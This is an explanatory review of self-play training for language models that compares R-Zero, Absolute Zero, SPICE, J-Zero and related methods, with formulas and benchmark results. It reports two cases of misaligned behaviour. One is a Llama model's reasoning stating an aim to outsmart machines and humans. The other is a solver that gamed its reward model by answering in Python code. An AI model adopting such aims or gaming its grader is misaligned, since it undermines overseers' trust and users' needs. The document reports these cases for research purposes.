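# Language model self-play: tasks drawn from documents compared with tasks the model invents

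## What is self-play for language models, and where can its tasks come from?

Self-play trains a computer program on games against itself, or on tasks it sets itself, instead of on examples that people prepare. Board games made the method famous. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017. In self-play for language models, the model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a task, such as a mathematics problem or a question about astronomy, and the solver tries to answer it.

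Self-play is attractive because it can supply training tasks. Training a model to reason normally takes large collections of questions with known answers, which people have to write and check. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more speculative reason, that a system that has surpassed humans may learn little from human tasks.

Self-play for language models needs a source of right answers, because a question in ordinary language has no rules that settle which answer is right, the way a board game's rules settle who won. The designs differ mainly in what that source is.

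### Learning from checkable answers

Self-play for language models builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. A simple program gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer matches the answer key (the answer treated as correct) and a 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. Each question needs an answer key but not a worked solution.

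In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that most of the method's success has come in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a numerical answer with the known solution or run the model's code against tests. Essays and conversations can't be checked in these ways.

Many self-play systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, or a close variant. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's score with the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this avoids training a second large network to estimate the expected score.

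The comparison is a short formula. If answer *i* earns the reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then pushes the model strongly towards each of the two right answers and weakly away from each of the six wrong ones. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing time used on the question. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the only update then comes from a side term in the formula that keeps the model from drifting too far.

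### The two roles, and why half is the target

Some papers call the proposer the Challenger or Questioner, and the solver the Reasoner. Some systems, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, use a single model that switches roles according to its prompt. Others, such as *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), start with two copies of the same model and train them separately.

The solver's reward is the 1 or 0 described above. According to Yang and colleagues, a proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails drifts towards meaningless, unsolvable questions, and one rewarded whenever the solver succeeds drifts towards trivial ones. Designers therefore tie the proposer's reward to the pass rate, the share of the solver's sampled answers that match the answer key, and usually make the reward highest when the pass rate is one half.

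The arithmetic behind that choice is simple. Call the pass rate p. Right answers score 1 and so lie 1 − p above the group's average, while wrong answers score 0 and lie p below it. The average squared distance from the mean, the variance, is then

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 when it succeeds one time in ten, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. The algorithm learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts, which is greatest for questions with a middling pass rate.

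Huang and colleagues support this with a result from earlier theoretical work. The result gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the current solver and the best solver that the training could reach. The bound is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is a fixed setting of the training procedure, and it also peaks at a pass rate of one half. It guarantees that a question with that pass rate leaves the solver something to learn, but as a lower bound it doesn't limit how much a question with a pass rate of one tenth might teach. It also assumes that the answer key is right.

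Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer most for tasks that the solver rarely solves. The reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but drops to zero for tasks that the solver always or never solves. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this formula with others in *SPICE*, a system that draws its tasks from documents, by changing only the proposer's reward. On a model with four billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues' formula led to an average benchmark score of 40.7. Huang and colleagues' formula, which peaks at a success rate of one half, led to 43.6, and a differently shaped curve with the same peak led to 44.9. These results favor giving the highest reward to tasks solved about half the time, though they come from one small model. The gap between the last two scores suggests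 that the shape of the curve matters as well as the position of its peak.

### Older relatives

The two-role scheme predates its use with language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues set two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, against each other. Alice acts in an environment, and Bob then has to repeat or undo what Alice did. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) extended the scheme to robots that handle objects, with Alice learning to set goals that Bob is likely to miss. Generating questions from documents is also an older idea. Liu and colleagues list several projects, among them WebInstruct and NaturalReasoning, that mined or generated large sets of questions from web text. Each project produced a fixed dataset, so the questions don't get harder as the model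 training on them improves.

Alice carries out each task before handing it over, which proves that the task is possible. A language model that writes a question has no such guarantee, because the question may have no answer or several, or the model may be wrong about the answer.

### What an outside source can supply

A self-play system can fill that gap from inside or outside the model, and the source can differ for each of three parts of a task: the content of the question, the answer key, and the admission filter, which decides whether a proposed task enters training. Sorting the main designs by the source of each part gives a grid.

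| Design | Content of the question | Answer key | Admission filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing external | The model's own knowledge | The solver's most common answer | Agreement among the solver's answers |
| Executor | The model's own knowledge | The output of a program run | Whether the program runs safely and repeatably |
| Stored documents | A passage from a corpus | An answer that the model takes from the passage | A format check |
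| Live search | Pages that a search engine returns | An answer drawn from those pages | Can include whether the pages suffice to answer the question |

Huang and colleagues built a system of the kind in the top row. Such systems have no outside answer key, so they have to make one, usually by a vote. The solver answers a question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the key, which is called a pseudo-label because the model itself produced it. The filter uses the same ten answers and keeps a question if between three and seven of them match the most common one.

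An executor is a program, such as a Python interpreter, that runs a task and returns its true output. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. Python also rejects programs that crash, use any software package on a list of risky ones, or give different outputs when run twice.

In the third row, a corpus, or collection of documents, replaces the model's memory. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer key from the text, while the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This difference in access is called information asymmetry. The corpus supplies the content and the answer key but not the filter. Liu and colleagues count a task as valid if its format is correct and software can parse it, so a badly framed question can pass.

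With live search, unlike stored documents, nobody assembles the collection beforehand. Yang and colleagues give the example of Search Self-play, a method for training models that research questions on the web. The proposer generates search questions, and a model answers them using the retrieved pages to produce the training targets. An answering step like this can also filter out faulty questions, because a question that a model can't answer even with all the relevant pages is probably faulty.

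In grounded self-play, which includes the document and search kinds, the proposer writes each task from an external document. In ungrounded self-play, the proposer writes tasks from the model's own knowledge. Researchers use the term "grounded" more loosely. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls the executor design "domain-specific grounded self-play" because Python anchors the answers. On the grid, an executor grounds the key and the filter but leaves the content to the model.

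### One question under three designs

Early in training, for example, Liu and colleagues' proposer wrote the question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" from a passage that gave the figure as 3,475 km. The same question, with invented numbers for the solver's attempts, shows how much the design matters.

With nothing external, the proposer writes the question from memory and the solver answers it ten times. Say five attempts give 3,475 km and the other five scatter over different figures. The vote makes 3,475 the key, the pass rate is one half, the question clears the filter, and training strengthens the right answer. But the solver might confuse the diameter with the radius, and five attempts might agree on 1,737 km instead. Then 1,737 becomes the key. The pass rate is still one half, the question still clears the filter, the proposer still earns its full reward, and training now strengthens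 a mistake. No number inside the system differs between the two cases. A pass rate measured against a pseudo-label is a measure of agreement, and it tracks correctness only as far as the solver's agreement does. (Huang and colleagues' main experiments ask for mathematics problems, where a vote is easier to take because answers are short and exact, but the mechanism is the same.)

An executor cannot answer the question as it stands, because a Python interpreter contains no facts about the Moon. The proposer has to turn the question into a computation, perhaps a program that multiplies a diameter by pi and rounds the result to give a circumference, with 3,475 as the input. Python returns 10,917, and that is the answer key no matter how many of the solver's attempts differ from it. If the proposer gets the diameter wrong and enters 1,737, Python returns 5,457, which is also a correct key because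 the task is only to predict what the program returns for that input. The executor guarantees the calculation but does not check the input against the real Moon, so the solver practices following a program without having its astronomy corrected.

With a stored document, the proposer reads the passage, asks for the Moon's diameter and records 3,475 km as the answer. The solver answers eight times without seeing the passage. If six attempts give 1,737 and two give 3,475, the pass rate is one quarter, and training favors the two attempts that match the recorded answer. The clearest difference from majority voting is that a solver that is usually wrong can still learn the right answer, provided at least one of its attempts is correct. However, the system now depends on the passage being accurate and on the proposer copying from it correctly.

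### What "internal" means

Every system in the grid depends on human text, because each starts from a pretrained model that has already learned from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. A proposer that writes questions from its own knowledge draws on what it retained from that text. Liu and colleagues describe the range of such a model's inventions as "merely a compressed representation of the original pretraining data". Huang and colleagues tell their proposer to avoid textbook clichés and famous contest problems, an instruction that would make little sense if the model had never seen any.

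People also choose the tools, prompts and benchmarks. Yang and colleagues use labels such as "human-free experience" for the more autonomous methods, but caution that these do not mean humans had no influence. Similarly, "zero data" in the subtitles of *R-Zero* and *Absolute Zero* means that the model receives no collection of human questions and answers during the self-play stage.

The main difference between grounded and ungrounded self-play is therefore that a grounded proposer can consult a document while writing a task, while an ungrounded one relies on what the model learned in training. Some of the documents may have been in the model's pretraining data. Even then, the proposer can copy exact wording and figures from the text, including details that the model retained only partly or not at all.

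## How does a model train on tasks it invents, and how far does it get?

The clearest example of a model training on tasks it invents is R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, which uses nothing external. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one pretrained model and take turns training. Each trains once per iteration, and the main experiments run for three iterations.

### One iteration of R-Zero

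The proposer trains first, while the solver stays frozen. R-Zero prompts the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition mathematics problems and to write a new one that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. It also asks the proposer for a final answer, but takes the answer key from a vote among the solver's ten answers instead.

The proposer's main reward depends on the pass rate p:

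r = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

A question scores the maximum of 1 when five of the ten answers match. It scores 0.6 with three or seven matches, 0.2 with nine, and 0 with ten. Because the most common answer always matches itself, p can't fall below one tenth. A question so muddled that all ten answers differ therefore scores 0.2, the same as one on which nine answers agree.

With this reward alone, a proposer could keep repeating one good question. R-Zero discourages that with BLEU, a machine-translation metric that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Within each batch, the system groups questions with heavily overlapping wording, then subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. If 30 questions in a batch of 100 are near copies, each loses 0.3, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. The penalty applies only within a batch, so it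 doesn't discourage repeating a question in a later one. A question in the wrong format earns zero.

After five training steps (a step is one update of the model's weights), the proposer is also frozen and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The admission filter keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match. The upper limit removes questions the solver has already mastered. The lower limit is a rough quality check, since widely scattered answers often mean a question is ambiguous or the vote is unreliable. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, and the next iteration begins with the improved solver.

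### What R-Zero gains, and from which parts

Three iterations raised the average score of Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to either 49.07 or 49.93 (the paper's tables give both figures). The eight-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 53.7. Two models derived from Meta's Llama family gained less, at 2.7 and 2.1 points. Gains also varied by test. The smaller Qwen model rose from 38.2 to 52.9 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, but fell from 10.3 to 9.6 on the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

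Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects, even though every practice question was mathematical. On three tests of general reasoning, the 4B model's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2 and the 8B model's from 32.0 to 34.5. When Huang and colleagues dropped the instruction to write only mathematics, the 8B model did slightly better on both kinds of test and the 4B model did about the same.

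R-Zero's invented questions did about as well as one human collection of labelled mathematics problems, and using both did better than using either alone. Trained with the same algorithm on the labelled problems, the 4B model scored 48.99, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. Two iterations of R-Zero followed by the labelled problems brought the 4B model to 51.34. The 8B model scored 53.15 with the labelled problems alone and 56.84 with R-Zero followed by the labelled problems.

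Much of the gain, at least for the bigger model, comes from training on questions the model writes itself, with answers chosen by vote, even if the proposer never learns to target the solver's weak points. Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. The 4B solver scored 45.0, achieving about a third of the full gain, and the 8B solver scored 52.1, achieving about two thirds.

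Removing either the repetition penalty or the filter lowered the 4B model's scores. Without the penalty, its mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Without the filter, that average fell less, to 47.4, but the general-reasoning average dropped to 26.7, almost back to the untrained model's score. Unfiltered questions include more ambiguous ones with unreliable answer keys, and training on those seems to hurt the solver most outside mathematics.

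### Rise and decline

The improvement doesn't continue for long. Huang and colleagues tracked the mathematics average of three model sizes through four iterations:

| Model size | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

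The smallest model peaks after one iteration, the middle one after two (by a hundredth of a point, which means little), and the largest after three. Larger models seem to keep improving for longer, although three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. Most of the gain comes early, with the 4B model gaining 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first 15 steps. The paper calls the decline after the peak "collapse", which is rather strong for this table, since every model ends well above its starting score and the 1.7B model partly recovers.

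*R-Diverse* (2026), which presents a variant of R-Zero designed to reduce repetition, reports worse results from a later re-run of the original R-Zero. The 4B model rose to 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth, roughly the score of the untrained model. The 8B model fell only to 53.1.

Wrong pseudo-labels become more common as the questions get harder, but Huang and colleagues found no single error rate at which the decline begins. They suspect that a loss of variety in the training data contributes. Separating the proposer from the solver also helps. When they used one set of weights for both, the 4B model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first iteration and had fallen to 43.9 after the fourth. They guess that a model becomes overconfident when it both sets and solves its problems.

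### Invented tasks with computed answers

Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, still trains on invented tasks but replaces the unreliable vote with a code executor. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that Python computes, and the system hides one of the three from the solver.

In a deduction task the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task it sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. Several inputs may work, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives the right output. In an induction task the solver sees half of a set of input–output pairs, along with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Python tests that program on the other half, so the solver can't pass by listing the cases it saw.

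Training can start from a single program that returns its input. Valid tasks go into a store, and for deduction and abduction, the proposer's prompt includes a few stored tasks and an instruction to write something different. With a fixed prompt and no past examples, the mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1. Training on deduction tasks alone caused a larger drop.

The gains extend beyond programming. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialized for code rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it had never trained on directly. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. As with R-Zero, much of the improvement doesn't depend on training the proposer. The general-purpose model of the same size rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method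 and to 45.4 when only the solver was trained.

Bigger models gained more: 5.7 points for a 3B coding model, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. On tests that resemble the training tasks, the 3B model appeared to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. Python's answer keys are always correct, so a small model can evidently stop improving even when it isn't trained on wrong answers.

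Correct answer keys don't guarantee a better result either. R-Zero trains on mathematics problems whose keys may be wrong, while Absolute Zero trains on programming tasks with reliable keys. Yet when Huang and colleagues compared the two on mathematics, R-Zero scored higher, with 49.9 against 46.4 on the 4B Qwen model and 53.7 against 52.7 on the 8B. Over a few iterations, at least, training in the tested subject helped more than having correct keys. On general reasoning, neither system was consistently ahead, and Absolute Zero did clearly better on the smallest model derived from Llama, with 16.0 against 11.1.

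An executor checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. With a Llama model, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw disturbing text in that reasoning, including a stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that this kind of self-play still needs human oversight, even though people no longer supply the tasks.

### Training without right answers

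Neither a vote nor an interpreter can grade a letter of resignation or a travel plan, so a system needs another signal of quality to train on requests for them.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, take the signal from a reward model, a separate model that scores answers and that its makers train on examples of preferred and rejected answers. One Llama model with three billion parameters plays both roles. The solver tries to get a high score, and the proposer earns more the lower the solver's average score is, with no preference for tasks of middling difficulty. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI grader compares two models' answers to everyday requests, the trained model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing dataset of requests, with the same reward model, gave 40.9%. (The original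 model would win a third of the time against itself, because ties count separately.)

The game sometimes degenerated. With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well but was not useful. Kuba and colleagues gave both roles a second score, for which a frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange on seven simple criteria. They report that training could then run stably more or less indefinitely, but acknowledge that the reward model's judgment limits how good the solver can get.

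G-Zero does without a judge altogether. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, a paper with the same first author as *R-Zero*, have the proposer write each request together with a short hint about how to answer it well. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is in view:

δ = average over the answer's words of [log P(word | request) − log P(word | request and hint)],

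where each probability also takes into account the words that came before, and "words" are strictly the word fragments that the model reads and writes. If the request is easy, the hint adds nothing and δ is near zero. The same happens if the request is hard but the hint is useless. The proposer therefore earns most for hard requests with hints that would change the solver's answer. The solver then learns from pairs of answers, through a method that makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted one less likely when no hint is present.

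The system doesn't check whether the hinted answer is better, and a misleading hint shifts the probabilities too. Huang and colleagues keep only the half of the pairs with the lower δ, partly because a very large shift can mean that the hint gave the answer away. They also prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the method, but it weakens as the number of wrongly ordered pairs grows. It therefore depends on how often the hinted answer is better, which the system doesn't check. The measured gains are modest. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for an 8B Llama model.

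### Does ungrounded self-play have to plateau?

There is a simple argument that training on invented tasks must eventually stop improving the model. A majority vote among the solver's answers can only train it towards the answer it already gives most often. This helps while the majority is right more often than a single attempt, but once the solver gives the majority answer nearly every time, further voting on that question has almost no effect. A fixed judge imposes a similar limit, because it stops being useful when the solver's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. The proposer can keep writing new questions, but it too has only the original model's knowledge.

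R-Zero's decline fits this argument, and so do other results. The position paper *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two mathematics models trained repeatedly on pseudo-labels. By the third iteration, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

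In the *R-Diverse* re-run, the original R-Zero lost its gains, while the modified version improved in all five iterations and reached 52.6 on mathematics with the 4B model and 56.5 with the 8B. This is the first piece of evidence that an early peak can be a fault of one design rather than a general rule. Five iterations are too few to show whether the modified version would peak later.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report in *J-Zero* that a 4B model improves steadily through ten iterations, both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In the same comparison, R-Zero and G-Zero peak at the second iteration. J-Zero adds a judge to the two roles and trains the judge as well.

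Within an iteration, the judge first stays fixed and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average score, less a repetition penalty taken over from R-Zero. The system keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, a counterpart to R-Zero's rule of three to seven matches, and the solver trains to raise its scores on them. Then comes the new part, eight training steps for the judge on pairs of answers, with the loss

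L = −log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)).

Here J is the judge's raw score for an answer to task x, y⁺ is the answer that should score higher, y⁻ is the other answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the judge scores y⁺ well above y⁻.

J-Zero picks the winner in each pair of answers by how the answers were produced, because a judge that picked the winners itself would only reinforce its own judgments. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer is labeled the winner over the proposer's answer to the same task, because the solver has trained to answer tasks and the proposer only to make them hard. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers those, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is labeled the winner over the solver's single-attempt answer. These pairs are meant to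 keep the judge ahead of the solver by showing the judge answers slightly better than the solver can yet produce unaided.

However, the assumed order is often wrong. Chu and colleagues had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. The combined answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time in each of the first three, then climbed to between 70% and 80%. Since the two kinds of pair enter in equal numbers, only about 55% of the judge's first training pairs were in the right order according to Claude, little better than chance. Even so, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard cases, where the better answer has the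 plainer style.

The solver had the best results in the comparison. For the 4B model, the average score on tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following) rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero at its best. On open-ended tasks, the average rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. An 8B model improved by similar amounts.

A version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for three iterations, then levelled off at 52.7 on checkable tasks and 16.4 on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that training the judge prolongs the improvement. The frozen-judge version still achieved about four fifths of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and three fifths of its gain on open-ended ones.

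J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, rather than as a copy of the model under training. It comes from the same family that Kuba and colleagues used, and its developers trained it on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. J-Zero counts as ungrounded self-play because the model invents all its tasks, but its standard for grading answers came from outside. Its ten iterations therefore don't refute the strict form of the argument for a plateau, which concerns a system with no outside information. A test of that form would start the judge from the same base model as the other two roles. Chu and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work.

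Their explanation, that the solver stalls when it reaches the limit of the judge's ability, also doesn't fully account for one result. If it were right, a smaller judge should stop the solver sooner. When they repeated the experiment with a judge of three billion parameters, the solver scored slightly lower on checkable tasks, but on open-ended tasks it scored 19.6 with the frozen small judge and 16.4 with the frozen large one. Training the judge helped at both sizes.

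The claim that the older systems peak at the second iteration comes from Chu and colleagues' own re-runs. In the original R-Zero experiments, the 4B model peaked at the third. Chu and colleagues stopped each run as soon as the average on either kind of task began to fall, so R-Zero, which trains only on mathematics, could be stopped because its chat answers got worse. This rule also misses any later recovery, like the one the 1.7B model made in the original R-Zero experiments. The original G-Zero paper covers only two rounds, so it can't show whether performance peaks at the second.

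Published comparisons sometimes differ even on whether a method helps or hurts. In the G-Zero experiments of Huang and colleagues, R-Zero made Qwen3-8B-Base worse at following instructions, lowering its score on the strictest measure of a standard test from 43.1 to 37.6. In the re-run by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero raised the same model's score on that measure from 46.4 to 50.5. Prompts, training settings and the choice of checkpoint can all shift such scores by several points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods.

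The open-ended scores are also open to doubt because AI graders award them. In the position paper by Yu and colleagues, two reward models picked the better answer in only 47% and 43% of comparisons where length, formatting or tone could mislead. A solver that trains against a reward model might learn a style that also raises its scores from other AI graders. J-Zero's improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard cases is evidence against this, and its gains on checkable tasks don't depend on subjective judgment. The results also vary with the model. A 3B Llama model gained 1.9 points on checkable tasks and only 0.35 on open-ended ones. Ten iterations amount to 150 training steps for the solver, and Chu and colleagues tested no model above eight billion parameters.

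Ungrounded self-play does not always plateau after two or three iterations. Changing the proposer's incentives or the grading can postpone the plateau, though nobody has yet shown how far. The most radical experiment so far, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), starts without even a pretrained model. Its generator searches through the programs of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, for output that is useful to learn from. Neither the generator nor the learner trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of natural data improve steadily and predictably as the computing budget grows. This improvement in prediction is still far short of the ability to solve competition problems.

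## How does self-play from documents work, step by step?

Self-play from documents keeps the proposer and the solver but gives the proposer documents to read. SPICE, which Liu and colleagues at Meta released in October 2025, uses a single pretrained model for both roles. Its corpus contains 20,000 documents of mathematical and general web text, with no ready-made questions or labels.

### One training step of SPICE

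Training runs for 640 steps, and each step starts with 128 passages. For each passage, the system picks a document at random and takes a segment of up to 5,992 tokens, or several pages of text. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

The proposer reads a passage and chooses a question format. Multiple choice suits a passage with several connected ideas, which can supply three plausible wrong options as well as the right one. Free form suits a passage that leads to one precise answer, such as a whole number, a formula, or a name or technical term of at most three words. Both formats have short answers, so a simple program can grade questions about history or biology as well as algebra.

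Next, the proposer writes a question and its answer key. The question has to make sense on its own because the solver sees only the question. SPICE allows up to 1,024 attempts per passage to get at least one valid (correctly formatted) task. The system then keeps eight of these attempts, with the same proportion of valid ones as in the full set. If a quarter of all the attempts were valid, two of the eight will be.

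The model then switches roles and answers each valid question eight times, reasoning step by step without seeing the passage. A program called Math-Verify compares the final answers with the answer key. It accepts equivalent mathematical expressions and requires an exact match for everything else. The pass rate determines the proposer's reward.

In the last stage, the system updates the model. To train the solver, it picks one valid question per passage at random, so that the two roles contribute similar amounts of data. It then applies Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight, which Liu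 and colleagues regard as noise. With one right answer in eight, for example, it raises that answer's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.65.

SPICE computes the averages separately for the two roles, comparing proposals with proposals and answers with answers. It then uses both sets of advantages to update the same weights, so the model starts the next step slightly changed in both roles.

### Why the solver doesn't see the passage

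If the solver could read the passage, it could answer most questions by copying the right phrase. With the passage hidden, it has to recall the answer or work it out. Hiding the passage also distinguishes SPICE from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents to help a model answer a query. As Liu and colleagues explain in a later overview, SPICE uses the document to make a question and a checkable answer, then withholds the document from the solver.

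SPICE argues that self-play without documents suffers from information symmetry. The proposer and the solver have the same knowledge, so the proposer can't set a genuine challenge, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. The argument can't be right as stated, because R-Zero and Absolute Zero both improve their solvers without giving the proposer any extra information.

One reason they can improve is that setting a problem is often easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from the product is hard. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different group, build on this in the position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They cite a result about one-way permutations, functions that are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. A learner with limited computing time is more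 uncertain about the input given the output than about the output given the input, and the gap grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the problem's size. A model can therefore set itself problems that it can't readily solve, even though it learns no new facts by doing so. They note that a document can add information that the model's weights lack.

A grounded proposer can have two advantages over the solver. It may have information the solver lacks, and its task may be easier. The question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" uses only the first advantage. Late in training, SPICE's proposer used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during eclipses. Given the moon's size and distance, and that the star is as wide as the Sun, the solver must find the distance to the star. This requires recalling the Sun's diameter and setting up a proportion,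 so the question uses both advantages.

*SPARK* (2026) describes a related system that uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by labeled relations, instead of documents. The proposer builds each question by following a path through the graph, and the solver sees neither the graph nor the path. The paper calls this information asymmetry "the sole source of the learning signal". It concludes that the variety of paths limits how many new challenges the proposer can set.

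However, hiding the passage limits what the solver can learn. If a fact is entirely new to the solver and can't be worked out, all eight free-form answers will probably be wrong, so the solver learns nothing from the question. This kind of reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the solver already gives some of the time, so training on the corpus can correct inconsistent answers more easily than it can add new facts.

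Multiple-choice questions loosen that limit. A solver that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, and training then makes the correct choice more likely. A lucky guess can therefore teach the solver a new fact, but training also reinforces the reasoning that came before the guess, even if it was bad.

### The proposer's reward

With v = p(1 − p) as the variance of the solver's scores, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

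r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

Like the variance, the reward peaks at a pass rate of one half. With eight answers, only a few values are possible:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Pass rate p | Variance v | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The values for five to eight correct answers mirror these, so a question that the solver always answers correctly earns the same low reward as one it never answers correctly. The reward changes little around the middle and falls steeply towards the ends. R-Zero's formula drops in a straight line, so it would give 0.5 to a question with two correct answers, while SPICE gives 0.82.

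An invalid attempt earns −0.1. Suppose that three of a passage's eight attempts are invalid, and that the solver answers the other five questions correctly 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 times. The average reward is about 0.29. The question with four correct answers then has an advantage of +0.71, the question with none has −0.24, and each invalid attempt has −0.39. Training therefore pushes the proposer away from unsolved questions, but less strongly than from invalid attempts.

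This causes a small problem when every valid question about a passage is far too hard. Each of them earns 0.04 while invalid attempts earn −0.1, so the proposer learns to write more questions like them, even though the solver learned nothing from them. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same step with pages from the open web, but skips the update for any page where the solver's answers to each valid question are either all right or all wrong.

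The evidence for aiming at one half is mixed. Liu and colleagues also tried a flat reward of 1 for every question that the solver sometimes but not always gets right. The average score was 41.4, well below the 44.9 from SPICE's own curve, which suggests that the middle of the range is worth targeting. But *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that R-Zero's formula lowered final validation accuracy by 2% on Absolute Zero's coding tasks. The paper suggests that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design. The best target may also depend on the kind of task.

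### Lucky guesses and half-remembered facts

The pass rate doesn't show why an answer was right. If the solver can only guess on a four-option question, its expected pass rate is 25%, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.82. The average reward over many such questions is lower, about 0.68, because the number of lucky guesses varies and one time in ten all eight guesses miss. If the solver can rule out two obviously wrong options before guessing, the expected pass rate is 50%, where the reward peaks. A problem that needs a long derivation, and that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, gets a reward of only 0.37.

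The reward alone therefore can't distinguish questions that require reasoning from trivia. For that, SPICE relies on the proposer's instructions, which have eight steps for a multiple-choice question. The proposer must avoid asking about single stated facts, simple definitions and isolated numbers, and look for relationships that span different parts of the passage. Before writing the question, it must describe the easy version it will avoid and the shortcuts it will block.

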